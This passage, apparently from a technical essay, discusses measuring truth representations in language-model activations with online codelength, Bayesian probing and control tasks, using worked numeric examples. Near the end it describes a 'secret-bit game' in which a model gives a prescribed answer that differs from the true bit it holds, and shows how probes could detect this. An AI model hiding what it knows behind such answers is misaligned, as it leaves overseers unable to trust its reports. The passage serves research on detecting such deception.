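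The most relevant results on truth are comparisons of AUROC. Aiersilan found that MLP probes rarely beat linear ones by more than 0.01, which makes a large difference in codelength less likely. Scores on ordinary-language benchmarks peaked between blocks 13 and 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and between blocks 19 and 25 of 28 in Qwen, so those blocks would be sensible places to measure codelength first.

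But AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements, while codelength also depends on the probabilities the probe gives them. Giving one true statement a probability of 0.001 adds about 10 bits to the code, as much as 100 statements at 0.1 bits each. Aiersilan's linear probes for the synthetic statements could have longer codes than the MLPs despite near-perfect AUROCs, because short training may have left their scores off centre. To make the comparison fair, a researcher would train both probes for long enough and rescale their outputs after each block, using only labels that Alice had already sent.

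### Dependence on the agreed procedure

A codelength depends on the probe and how it is trained, as well as on the activations. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* lists the architecture, optimizer and initialization among the things that the sender and receiver must share. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the online code as measuring information relative to a learning algorithm, and warns against interpreting its own related measure as information in a representation.

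The choice of block sizes alone can change the codelength severalfold. If Alice sent 10 labels and then used the resulting probe to encode the other 990, the codelength would be $10 + 990\times 0.6 = 604$ bits instead of 151.5, with the same activations and probe. Even a careful online code can be longer than the alternatives. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) found that online estimates of the information in a model were typically several times larger than estimates from a code in which a changing teacher model guides the learner.

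The number of bits therefore means little by itself, but comparing codes from the same procedure can still be informative. Block size is easy to deal with for a linear truth probe, because retraining it after every few statements takes little computing. Whitney and colleagues point out that the order of examples can matter a great deal in small datasets, and averaging over many random orders reduces that problem.

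Choices made after seeing the results should count toward the code length. A researcher who tries 1,000 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and reports the shortest code should add 10 bits, because Alice would need that many to tell Bob which combination she used. This addition makes little difference to a saving of 848.5 bits, but it would cancel a saving of 10 bits.

Voita and Titov's results suggest that rankings by codelength are fairly stable across probe designs, but a stable measure can still miss real differences. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) calculated online codelengths for types of phrase from versions of CoVe, a network that produces word vectors in context. Versions with lower loss on their original training task tended to have shorter codes, but codelength didn't distinguish between versions with losses from 1.9 to 2.5. It could miss a difference between layers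 in the same way.

Codelength also depends on what else the activations contain. In the Gaussian example used for learning curves, a probe with enough training data can decode the clear truth feature almost perfectly whether the activations have 50 dimensions or 5,120. With the four blocks above, and with the probe's confidence matched to its accuracy, the code would take about 29 bits in 50 dimensions and 426 in 5,120. The code is longer in 5,120 dimensions because the truth direction is harder to find, even though the activations contain just as much information about truth.

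### Bayesian versions of the code

Bayesian probing removes some of the arbitrary choices. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, score a probe and a representation together by the evidence, the probability they give to all the labels once one averages over the prior:

$$p(y_{1:n}\mid h_{1:n}) = \int p_\theta(y_{1:n}\mid h_{1:n})\,\alpha(\theta)\,d\theta = \prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1},h_{1:i}).$$

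Taking $-\log_2$ of the product gives an online code with blocks of one statement, in which Bayesian updating replaces retraining. Because the product equals a single joint probability, the order of the statements no longer matters. The variational code is related to it by

$$L_{\text{var}} = -\log_2 p(y_{1:n}\mid h_{1:n}) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\beta\,\Vert\,p(\theta\mid y_{1:n},h_{1:n})\big).$$

The variational code is therefore too long by exactly the amount that $\beta$ diverges from the true posterior distribution over the weights. The quality of this approximation varies, which may explain why variational codes do well in some studies and badly in others.

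Immer and colleagues choose the best probe for each representation from a set of linear and MLP designs with different amounts of weight decay. Random representations never scored higher than trained ones in their 28 tasks. A linear probe was enough for random representations, but BERT sometimes did better with an MLP. They object to using linear probes to measure how easily information can be extracted, partly because even a linear probe can be too complex for a task and overfit. This objection matters less in tests for truth when the hypothesis is that the signal is linear. A researcher can then report the best evidence among linear probes and the best among MLPs separately.

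Researchers must still choose a prior, and a poor choice can worsen a probe's predictions. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) gave their MLP probes a broad prior. When labels were scarce, the probes predicted grammatical relations worse with BERT-like representations than with no representation, because they overfitted the few examples. Vectors from fastText, which represent words without context, did not cause this problem.

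Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is the reduction in expected loss that the activations bring after $N$ labelled examples $d_N$:

$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_N) = H_\theta(T\mid d_N) - H_\theta(T\mid R,d_N).$$

Without the activations, a balanced truth label takes about 1 bit to encode, so in the worked example this quantity is 0, 0.4, 0.75 and 0.9 bits in the four blocks. Multiplying each value by the size of its block and adding the results gives 848.5 bits, exactly what the online code saves. The two methods therefore use the same curve, which Pimentel and Cotterell prefer to show directly.

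They have good reason, because codelength grows without limit as a dataset does. If the loss stays at 0.1 bits, 10,000 statements would take 1,051.5 bits, and almost all of the increase would come from residual errors rather than from learning the rule. The surplus description length that Whitney and colleagues propose avoids this by counting only the loss above a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the example's surplus is $10\times0.9 + 40\times0.5 + 150\times0.15 = 51.5$ bits, however many statements Alice adds. This makes it a better summary than the full code for comparing truth probes from datasets of different sizes.

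### Control tasks and control functions

Selectivity compares real labels with control labels. Pimentel and colleagues proposed keeping the labels and degrading the activations instead. Their control function $c$ replaces each activation with something less informative, such as a vector for the word without its context, and they define the gain as

$$G = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R).$$

Measured by the probes' losses, the difference is $G + D_c - D_R$, where $D_c$ and $D_R$ are the penalties for imperfect fitting.

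Zhu and Rudzicz showed that selectivity measured by loss has an error of the same form. They concluded that controlling the labels is equivalent to controlling the activations when the randomization is perfect. Both methods can be written as the length of a control code minus the length of the real code.

Sending 1,000 shuffled truth labels takes about 1,000 bits, as does sending the real labels with activations that carry no information about truth, provided the probes are not overconfident. This equivalence fails for an entity-level control. A probe that memorises well could send the random labels for 2,992 city statements in about 748 bits, whereas the real labels would need about 2,992 bits if the activations carried no information about truth. The equivalence requires control labels that are independent of the activations, and labels assigned by city or by word are not.

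In tests for truth, the code length for the entity-level control shows how easily the probe can memorise labels, while the code length for degraded activations shows how much information the trained network adds beyond what the wording provides.

### Correlates of truth compress too

A more serious objection is that a short code shows that the activations contain some regularity, but not that the regularity is truth. As with learning curves, a noisy correlate can do better than truth itself when there are few labels. Suppose one layer contains a signal that agrees with truth 90% of the time and that a probe can use immediately, so that each label takes 0.47 bits. Another layer contains truth itself, but the probe needs 200 labels at 1 bit each to find it and makes no errors after that. With 300 statements, the codes are 141 and 200 bits long, so the correlate has the shorter code. The two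 lengths are equal at about 426 statements, and with 1,000 they are 469 and 200 bits. Plotting the code length of each block would show the second layer overtaking the first even with 300 statements, whereas the total would not.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* calls it perfect aliasing when a correlate agrees with truth on every example. The two then have the same code, however many examples Alice sends. In the secret-bit game, the true bit differs from the prescribed answer in conversations with rivals. If Alice sends those conversations last, the online code makes it easy to see when a probe has learned the prescribed answer instead of the true bit. Suppose a probe trained only on allies gives the prescribed answer a probability of 0.95 in each of 50 conversations with rivals. It then gives the true bit a probability of 0.05, so each label takes 4.3 bits and all 50 take 216, compared with 50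 bits for guessing. Negated statements sent after affirmative ones would test a probe that detects only whether a city and a country belong together in the same way. If Alice mixed the two kinds of statement from the beginning, the code would instead measure how readily a probe can find a direction that works for both.
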